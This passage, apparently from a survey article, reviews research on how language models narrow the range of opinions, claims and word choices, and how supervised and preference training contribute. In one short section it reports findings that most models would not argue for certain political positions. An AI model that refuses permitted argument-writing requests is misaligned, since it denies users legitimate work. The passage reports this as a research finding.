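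A direct test would give the same models two prompts, a plain request for a scissor statement and a request that spells out the three conditions, and show the results to readers. If the detailed prompt produces statements that divide readers as much as those by human writers with the same instructions, the plain prompt was the problem. If it doesn't, researchers could ask the models to pick proven scissor statements out of a mixed list. A model that can pick them out but never writes them probably defaults to familiar answers, while one that can't pick them out may lack information about what divides people.

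## How much of the range of human opinion do models reproduce on contested questions?

Old disputes are easier to study than new ones because people have already written down their positions. In the *New York Times* feature Room for Debate, for example, several invited writers answered the same question in short essays. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 of these essays, from 195 debates, with essays by five models, each from a different company.

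Gemini 3 Flash extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in the same debate substantially overlapped. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of the pairs they checked. Among the human arguments, 65.3% overlapped with no other in their group, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. Each model contributed one representative argument per debate, so the overlap was between different models.

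One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced arguments that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but stop aiming for total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others argued that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are mainly a search for the sacred.

Nine people have more chances to overlap than five models do, so the measure compares samples of equal size:

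$$U_m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number of others in the group that overlap with a given argument, and m is the sample size, which was at most five. If nine people write one argument each and only two of them agree, 78% of the arguments in the full group are unique. When a random sample of five includes one of those two arguments, there is a 50% chance that it leaves out the other, so the expected share of unique arguments rises to 89%.

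The human figure would probably be lower for ordinary readers, since an editor planning a debate has good reason to invite people who disagree, but that doesn't explain why the models overlap so much with each other. The gap was also large in *Boston Review* forums, where the human replies were about three times as long (78.6% unique for people, 18.4% for models).

Even when essays shared a main argument, people supported it in more varied ways than models did. In these essays, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' points. The models' points tended to be general and hedged, while people's points tended to be more concrete.

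The models' arguments varied much more when Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. Between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of the main arguments were unique. But each model matched only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. All five together matched 73.9%. They matched 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made.

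Many of the additional arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Each debate had only about five writers, so this is weak evidence that nobody holds those views. But it shows that a model can write very varied essays and still miss half of what a small panel of people would argue.

### Every book is a good book

Models can also narrow the range of verdicts. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, define the problem by comparing some attribute of model output with the same attribute of human text that was probably in the training data:

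$$\text{Dispersion}\bigl(h(x)\mid x\sim P_{\text{gen}}\bigr)<\text{Dispersion}\bigl(h(x)\mid x\sim P_{\text{src}}\bigr)$$

Here h extracts the attribute, such as whether a review is positive, and dispersion can be any measure of spread. The human texts were reviews from the website Goodreads, ten for each of 742 books. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, wrote up to ten reviews of each book at each setting, and a classifier labelled all the reviews positive or negative.

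Among human reviews, a book's average sentiment could be anywhere from 0 (all negative) to 1 (all positive). Among Llama 2 Chat's reviews, it was mostly above 0.85, even for books that had divided readers. If half of a book's reviews are positive, two random reviews disagree half the time. If 85% are positive, they disagree about a quarter of the time, and a reader who asks for one review will probably not learn that the book has critics.

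Wu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 and top-p settings from 0.90 to 1.00. They also tried a temperature that started at 10 and fell to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, and prompts asking the model to write the review as a particular person. They judged all of these insufficient. However, the models are old, and the basic prompt asked only for "a personalized review", without saying whether the reviewer liked the book.

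The same study found that narrowing can help on programming problems, where models used a smaller range of algorithms than people did but their solutions were more often correct and efficient. Opinions of a book aren't correct or incorrect in the way a program is, so a similar narrowing there only leaves out the views of readers who disliked it.

### Comments that rarely say no

US federal agencies usually publish a proposed regulation and invite public comments before adopting it. At least seven agencies report using AI tools to help analyse the comments, and people can also use a model to write one. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models raise the points that real commenters raise, by having five models comment on the same proposals the public had commented on. The test used 558 dockets, the files for individual rulemakings.

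The models opposed proposals much less often than people did. GPT-5 mini recommended a modification in 85.9% of its claims, compared with 43.8% of human claims. Outright opposition made up 5.1% of model claims and 30.4% of human ones. Some of the difference may be due to the benchmark's basic question, which is how the rule should change and so invites modifications.

GPT-5 mini also used a different mix of arguments than people did. About 60% of its claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's. Normative arguments, about what is right or fair, made up 4.5% of its claims and 26.6% of people's. Arguments from personal experience made up 0.8% of its claims and 5.8% of people's.

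Spangher and colleagues measured overlap by having another model judge whether a generated claim and a real one made the same point. The results for GPT-5 show the effects of different kinds of help.

| GPT-5 setup | Model's claims that a person also made | People's claims that the model also made |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| Seven personas, pooled | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Facts retrieved from other comments | 24.7% | 28.6% |

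The personas, which included a labour union and an industry representative, seem to help a lot in the last column, but mostly because the persona runs produced several times as many claims. The first column hardly changes. According to Spangher and colleagues, a persona changes a model's stance much more than its arguments. A model told to write as a union still argued mainly about procedure and costs, whereas three-quarters of real union claims were about safety.

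The first column is hard to interpret alone, because a human commenter can also make points that nobody else makes. The side the models take is more informative. When GPT-5 mini and a human commenter addressed the same point, the model agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with unions 48% of the time. Randomly chosen human commenters agreed with the others in their docket 75% of the time overall. Unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, which explains part of the model's lower agreement with unions.

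Spangher and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that the legal language of a proposed rule steers models towards writing like lawyers and officials. That would explain why the models sounded like real commenters but missed much of what those commenters wanted to say.

### How many views fit in one answer?

Someone who asks a chatbot about gun control may want a summary of the debate, not a single opinion. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as reasonable, and a model could in principle cover all of it in one reply. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how close models come. This is another kind of coverage, counted in viewpoints instead of distances between embeddings:

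$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{viewpoints that the answer represents}}{\text{all viewpoints found among participants}}$$

The study recruited 1,208 Americans, who each considered three of 60 questions. They wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

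Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position. An answer representing only these two viewpoints would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters would raise the score to 0.66, even though the other four would still be missing.

The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Always representing exactly one viewpoint would have scored 0.17, so the models represented more than one side. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it, coverage rose only to 0.69. Coverage was lower on US political questions (0.22 to 0.36) than on other questions about values (0.37 to 0.49).

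The weighted scores are more surprising. They averaged 0.48, and most models scored below the 0.52 that an answer representing only the largest group would have received. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether an answer represents them. The threshold is also demanding, since someone whose opinion gets one sentence in six might reasonably rate the answer 3. A short summary written by a person might not come close to 1.0 either.

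Weighting by popularity can hide the loss of minority opinions, and simulated surveys can remove them. Suppose 70% of people in every demographic group support a policy. If a model gives each simulated respondent their group's most likely answer, the survey will show 100% support. Sampling from the correct probabilities would preserve the 30% minority, but sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would shrink it to about 16%.

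Models can also cover fewer opinions when the prompt reveals the user's own belief, because they leave out opposing views. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single opinions, grouped those with the same meaning, and checked how many of the groups a model's answers covered.

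Stating a belief in the prompt also made the models worse at judging what other people think. In one test based on a forum where users judge each other's personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% of the time when the prompt included a belief.

These results depend on another model to decide whether an answer contains an opinion. Mundada and colleagues' judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 pairs, and most of its errors were in finding opinions that weren't there, so the true coverage may be lower. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from debates on the website Kialo and discussions on Reddit, found that models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. They also misread concessions. For example, a judge could count two positions in "Hunters have a point, but the law should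 change", which expresses only one.

The human viewpoints that models are compared against need checking too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this set depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who decided which were defensible. Reddit's users, for example, are disproportionately male, and a model that covered all their opinions could still miss many held by other people.

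### Fewer claims than a search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted claims about the world instead of opinions, because differences of opinion often start with differences in what people have read. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as marriage, nuclear weapons and the Falklands War. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and an algorithm grouped claims with the same meaning.

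The measure of variety is the effective number of ideas, applied to claims. Comparing equal numbers of claims would be unfair, because a sample large enough to include nearly all of a repetitive model's distinct claims may include only a small share of a varied model's claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was from how many claims appeared only once or twice, then cut the models' samples down to the same level of completeness. For example, if 100 of 1,000 claims appear only once, the sample is about 90% complete.

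The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), an article about a study of language models, reports that every model tested gave a narrower range of claims than the top 40 pages of a Google search. GPT-5 was the most varied model, but it was still at least 18.7% less varied than the search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the models'.

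Forty web pages have many authors, however, and few people read past the first several. The comparison shows how much variety is available from each source, not how much a typical user sees. It also counts distinct claims whether or not they are true, so a page of misinformation could make the search look better.

Newer models generally gave more varied answers, except in the Qwen family. This is some of the best evidence against the view that models are steadily becoming more uniform. Giving a model search results also increased variety, but larger models gave less varied answers. The models came from only four families and were released by 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

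### Several opinions in one reply

A model's answers to the same question can look more alike because each one covers more opinions. Suppose a base model gives five short answers, each with a different opinion, and an assistant gives five long answers that each list all five opinions. The assistant's answers are nearly identical, but every user sees the whole range. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that something like this explains much of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training. It found that assistants' longer answers combined information from several of the base model's answers and left out irrelevant or unhelpful material.

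In 2023, Hayati and colleagues reported that GPT-4, when given a structured prompt, produced nearly as wide a range of perspectives as crowd workers. Kim and colleagues' results for newer models are less encouraging, but they too found that asking for variety brings out many arguments that an ordinary answer omits.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a single answer. If assistants included the whole range of opinion in each reply, people with different views should all feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' scores of around 0.4 suggest that assistants do this only partly. Still, a measure that compares repeated answers will underestimate how many views a user gets from a model that writes balanced summaries.

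### Declining to take a side

A developer may also want a model to avoid giving its own opinions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report, for instance, that when Meta released Llama 4, it said it wanted the model to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". That goal should lead the model to describe more opinions, even though it limits which ones the model favours.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models to take a side on 107 issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They wrote six neutral versions of each question and asked five models each version 15 times. On 26 issues, the five models' shares of "pro" answers were all within ten percentage points of each other, and on 21 of those nearly every answer took the same side. For example, all the models said that AI is beneficial for society. On 12 issues, at least two models differed by more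 than 80 points. Four more models then answered questions on ten of the most disputed issues.

Individual models were often very consistent. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. A model that reproduced a 60–40 split in public opinion would give the minority answer in about 36 of 90 attempts. Whether it should do so depends on its use. Frequent changes of side would annoy a user who wants advice, but a model that never changed sides would be useless for simulating public opinion.

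Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose, doing so 83.3% of the time on gun control and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to avoid stating political views. The refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments from the website, even when it included the same number of arguments for each side.

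So Opus 4 could pick a side, and its refusals don't show that it hadn't learned the arguments. The experiment isn't a clean test of what it had learned, because the added arguments also gave it each side's views. A better test would ask for the strongest case for every position without asking the model to endorse any. Kim and colleagues' request for varied essays comes fairly close to this, and the jump in variety suggests that models have learned many arguments they don't normally give.

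The regulatory comments suggest the opposite. A model told to speak for a union has no need to be neutral, but this instruction didn't produce many more of the points that unions actually make. Giving GPT-5 retrieved facts raised the share of its claims that matched a real one by more than any persona did, which suggests that the model lacked information. But the facts came from other public comments, so they may also have made its claims resemble such comments.

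Some refusals are hard to classify. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for and found that most models were "unwilling or unable" to defend authoritarian positions, or economically right-wing but socially liberal ones. Most would argue for fairly extreme left-liberal positions. A policy of neutrality should affect both sides equally, so it can't explain this pattern alone.

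A model can also seem neutral because it leaves opinions out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with an earlier study's ratings of political slant and found that models covering more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, this could easily be chance. But a bland centrist answer could score well for neutrality while representing few people's views, so a developer that tests only for slant might not notice the missing views.

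Models can omit a dispute even when nobody asks for an opinion. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four models on 1,139 factual claims that sources or authorities disagree about, all taken from the database Wikidata. None reliably mentioned the disagreement, and turning on reasoning hurt more than it helped.

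## At which stage of training do the answers narrow?

To test whether models name the oak simply because "oak" is a common word, Parikh took all the answers that models in the census gave in each category and ranked them by their frequency in a broad mix of English texts. The modal answer ranked first in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in English as "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th of the 122 answers to "Pick a word".

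Frequency has some influence. Within a category, more common words tended to get more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But if models had picked among the candidates in proportion to their frequency, the modal answer would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%. The test slightly favours the frequency explanation, because the count for a word like "rose" includes the past tense of "rise". However, it doesn't rule out base training as a cause, because how often a word appears overall is different from how often it appears as an example of a tree.

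### One-word answers, stage by stage

To see when a preference appears, researchers need copies of one model from several points in its training. The big companies don't release these, but a few open projects do. Parikh ran each of the 96 census prompts 20 times at every stage of three such series and compared the answers with those of the 105 models. All three series used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for preference training, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning.

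| Share of answers matching the census's modal answer | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in every series. Each model's own answers also became less varied. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the average entropy per category fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 during this stage, and to 1.09 by the end of training. These values are equivalent to about nine, two and a half, and two equally common answers.

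The first step looks bigger than it is, because a base model often continues the prompt instead of answering it, and the scoring counts whatever word it finds. Suppose a base model names a tree only half the time, and 46% of those trees are oaks, so "oak" makes up 23% of its answers. If fine-tuning only taught it to name a tree every time, that share would double to 46% without any change in which trees the model prefers.

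Parikh avoided this problem by reading the models' probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. He compared the most popular answers in the census, about six per category. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the modal answer's share of the candidates' combined probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. So the base model already gave "oak" a higher probability than "maple", and fine-tuning widened the gap.

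This test can't detect a preference for a word outside the list of popular answers, and it is little help in finding where an answer like "serendipity" comes from. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never produced that word when asked about 200 times to pick a word. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and its share then fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these examples show a model using software tools, including an artificial random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word (21 times). Those examples may be the source of the answer, but nobody has retrained the model without them to check. The two smaller models never produced the word at any stage, in 50 tries each.

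*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring combination of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Rivers before post-training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested what supervised fine-tuning can add by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions and replies plus 30 example metaphors. None of the examples revealed the usual metaphors for the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still used rivers most often for time and shadows most often for doubt. Across the five topics, the most common image had an average share of 39%.

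They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's average share rose to 69%. When it used food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model didn't pick it up, even after 14 passes through the examples. In a follow-up, however, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it, so Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. Real fine-tuning data can easily contain that much repetition.

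Their other experiment needed no training. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", the base model compared time to many things, including rubber bands and worms. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same opening, it chose a river 87% of the time. The base versions of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B became repetitive too, but preferred a thief (85% and 76%). A base model can therefore give generic answers when the text sounds like an assistant. But base training data may already contain such text, as Fortier and colleagues suspect in Qwen3's case.

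The base model's most common answer can also change. In the printed sample answers, Olmo 3 7B compares time to a river rather than a thief after supervised fine-tuning. The prompt affects the choice of metaphor too. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, 82% of Llama's metaphors for time were rivers. When the three were less conventional, only 27% were, and the rest were spread over more than two dozen images.

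Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found much the same with numbers. They gave two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, 15 tasks such as picking a random digit or rolling a die. Each reply began with one of 100 set openings, ranging from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and they collected 2,000 valid answers per opening. In the base models, the most common number depended on the opening. For example, the most common digit was 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, every opening led to nearly the same distribution of answers.

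That distribution closely resembled one of the 100 the base model had produced. The later stages then increased the share of probability on its main options by about 43% in OLMo 2 and 28% in Tülu 3. Samanta and colleagues compare this to a crystal growing around a seed.

The weak point is that they chose the seed afterwards, as the closest match out of 100. They also found a match in the other project's base model. Perhaps both base models contain the same few distributions, or perhaps a match is easy to find among so many candidates. Predicting the seed before fine-tuning would settle this, and they leave that to future work. But the finding that the opening stops mattering after supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the seed.

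### The case against preference training

Earlier work attributed the narrowing mostly to preference training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF reduces variety relative to supervised fine-tuning. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, reached a similar conclusion with five pairs of open models. They simulated 150 people per model and asked each one twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. In a varied population, answers should differ more between two people than between one person's two attempts. In a second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. Models with preference training generally showed less variety between simulated people than their counterparts without it, and no model came close to the variety among real people.

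Comparisons like these can't show how much variety a model lost before preference training, because both models in a pair have usually been through supervised fine-tuning already. Only one of Murthy's pairs, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, starts from a base model, and it doesn't include a version with supervised fine-tuning alone. Another pair is Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr, but Zephyr was built from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral, so the two differ in more than preference training.

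Hamilton's results from old OpenAI models also suggest that RLHF alone doesn't cause the narrowing. The first model had only supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and the second, text-davinci-003, added RLHF. The topic software found no coherent theme in most stories from either. The repetition appeared in the third, gpt-3.5-turbo, which had further training for conversation. Hamilton still suspects that too much alignment training in general is the cause.

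*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares versions of the model Zephyr from each stage of training, including the base model. Liu collected ten answers from each version to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and used software to group answers with similar wording. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training. Liu concludes that preference training is the main cause of the narrowing.

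Those percentages amount to zero, three and eight questions. The measure also misses most of the narrowing, because it counts a question only when all its answers fall into one group. A drop from nine groups to two doesn't change the figure, but a drop from two to one does. Liu also reports the average number of groups, which fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 8.01 after preference training. But the model's uncertainty about each next word fell more than twice as much during preference training as during supervised fine-tuning. Depending on the measure, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 30% to 51% of the total change in Zephyr, so preference training clearly mattered there but wasn't the only cause.

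### One model, three results

Tülu 3 8B appears in several of these studies, so it shows how much the choice of test matters.

| Study | What it measured | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | Share of one-word answers matching the modal answer | 5% | 22% | 18% |
| Liu | Groups among ten answers to a factual question | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| Fortier and colleagues | Embedding similarity of answers to open-ended requests | not measured | 0.71 | 0.81 |

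After supervised fine-tuning, the model became slightly less conventional by Parikh's measure and slightly more varied by Liu's. By Fortier's, its answers became much more alike, with nearly all of the increase during preference training. (Fortier and colleagues used a slightly updated version, Tülu 3.1.)

Answer length may explain part of this. Longer answers can score as more alike because they share a style, which a one-word answer doesn't have. Fortier and colleagues note that formatting such as bold type became more common by the end of training.

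They also stress that answers are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. That is truer of Olmo 3 than of Tülu. Olmo 3 scored 0.79 and 0.81 at its two sizes and gained only 0.03 to 0.04 in later training. Tülu scored 0.71, which is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, so it isn't much evidence of convergence.

Different measures can't be the whole explanation, because how much each stage narrows the answers also varies when the measure stays the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two lines of Olmo 3 7B through the same three stages. The Think line writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. For 15 kinds of task, including summaries, mathematics and stories, they collected 16 answers per prompt and measured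 how far apart the answers' embeddings were. Here is how much of the base model's variety remained, on average.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Preference training reduced the variety of answers by 23 percentage points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data. The Instruct line's examples came from a wider range of sources, while the Think line's came from just two other models, which left little variety for preference training to remove.

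The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned version rather than the base model. Its variety therefore fell from 100% to 38%, rose to 62% with a second round of supervised fine-tuning, and then fell again. The rise is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. But retraining an already narrow model may have different effects, and nobody has yet trained the two lines from the same starting point with only the data changed.

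Six other versions skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the finished Think and Instruct models. In those two, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

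Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

Most of the preference-training studies start too late to show what supervised fine-tuning does, and the census starts early enough but uses answers too short to show changes in style. The evidence is fairly consistent once we allow for these differences. Base models already have favourite answers, supervised fine-tuning usually makes those answers appear reliably, and preference training narrows the answers further by an amount that depends heavily on the data and the earlier training. But apart from the three old OpenAI models, the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters and none with more than 70 billion, so extending these findings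 to GPT-6 or Claude is a guess.

### Differences between releases and laboratories

Outsiders can compare only the finished releases of commercial models. The most useful pair is DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, because they descend from the same base model. In the census, V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits of surprisal and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest of all 105 models. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. V3.2's answers included "Esperanto" for a language and "Charleston" for a dance.

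Most of this difference comes from how widely V3.2 spreads its answers. At temperature 0, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, so about two-thirds of the gap disappeared. The original base training was the same, so later training must have caused the difference, but it is hard to say which part because V3.2 had both a new reinforcement learning recipe and some continued training. DeepSeek's next two models scored between the two extremes, at 1.81 and 1.89.

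The country where a model was made seems to matter little. Models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54 bits, and those from Chinese laboratories averaged 1.59. Models that hobbyists or small companies had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50, and small open models averaged 2.33. These groups differ in size and age as well as in training, so the averages alone don't show that lighter post-training makes a model's answers more varied.

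Among 58 models from six major developers, newer models tended to give more conventional answers, as measured by lower surprisal, but the trend was weak (a rank correlation of −0.27). Part of it comes from mixing large and small models. Google's models, for instance, go from 2.11 bits for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Flash is the smaller, faster version. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Grok, Gemini's Flash models and Qwen's flagships still became more conventional over time.

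Claude is the main exception. Its scores fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest in the census. Some fifth-generation models then scored higher, with Opus 5 at 1.67, Fable 5 at 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Others stayed low, including Sonnet 5 at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35. The size-controlled correlation for the other five developers is −0.40, but Parikh decided to leave Claude out only after seeing the results, so that figure needs to be tested on future releases.

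## Why would training on human preferences favour the typical answer?

Preference training makes a model more likely to give replies that people like. This may narrow the model's answers partly because the training turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Raters may also score familiar text a little higher, although people can like uncommon answers too.

### The target of preference training

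A model in preference training has to earn a high reward while staying close to the model it started from. The second requirement exists because rewards are imperfect, and a model that pursues them without limit can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

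Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability for the same answer, and r(y) is the reward. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as its probabilities move away from the starting model's. β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

To find the best possible π, we can move the reward inside the logarithm, since r equals β ln e^(r/β):

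$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all answers. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The best model is therefore π\*, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Direct preference optimisation has the same target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the penalised objective in Bayesian terms, with the starting model as the prior, and show that maximising reward without the penalty makes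 a model collapse.

When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If β is 0.1 and answer a's reward is 0.2 higher than b's, the odds of a against b grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay at their starting value, whatever β is.

Nothing in this formula favours common answers. Suppose the five answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the fourth gets a reward 0.2 higher than the others. At β = 0.1, its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45, while the first answer's falls from 0.50 to 0.31. At β = 0.01, the same difference in reward multiplies the fourth answer's odds by nearly 500 million, so the model gives it practically every time.

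### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that common settings make a narrow range of answers the target of training, so the output is narrow even when training works perfectly. They count a target as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and most targets fail this test in one of two ways.

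A weak penalty lets small differences in reward produce huge differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen's team describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally common before training. The less likely answer will never appear in practice, though its probability is not zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but this is true only in a technical sense, because the paper's proof shows only that an answer with some probability to start with keeps some.

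The other failure occurs when rewards are equal but starting probabilities aren't. In mathematics, for example, training usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1. A correct solution that starts out fifteen times as common as another then stays fifteen times as common, whatever the value of β. The rarer solution can become as common only if its reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the starting ratio. At β = 0.1, the fifth answer in the example would need a reward 0.23 higher than the first answer's to become equally likely.

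GX-Chen and colleagues show that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, changes the shape of the target but doesn't remove either problem, though researchers often assume it preserves variety. In the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they add that under common settings the objective narrows the answers whichever algorithm developers use to optimise it.

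Their experiments give mixed support. In one, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the model already favoured. Under the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original mix. Chance may explain the difference, because the model learns from answers it has sampled, so a number that stops appearing can no longer earn a reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the aim of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully.

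The other experiment used a reward model and real requests from chatbot users, and the range of answers narrowed only slightly. With two standard training methods, the number of functionally different answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error. The spread of the answers' embeddings fell by about 12%, while the variety of wording rose.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training stops earlier. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no penalty, according to Karouzos and colleagues, yet answers from its Think line became slightly more varied during that stage.

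### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, on the assumption that the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b depends on the reward gap:

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

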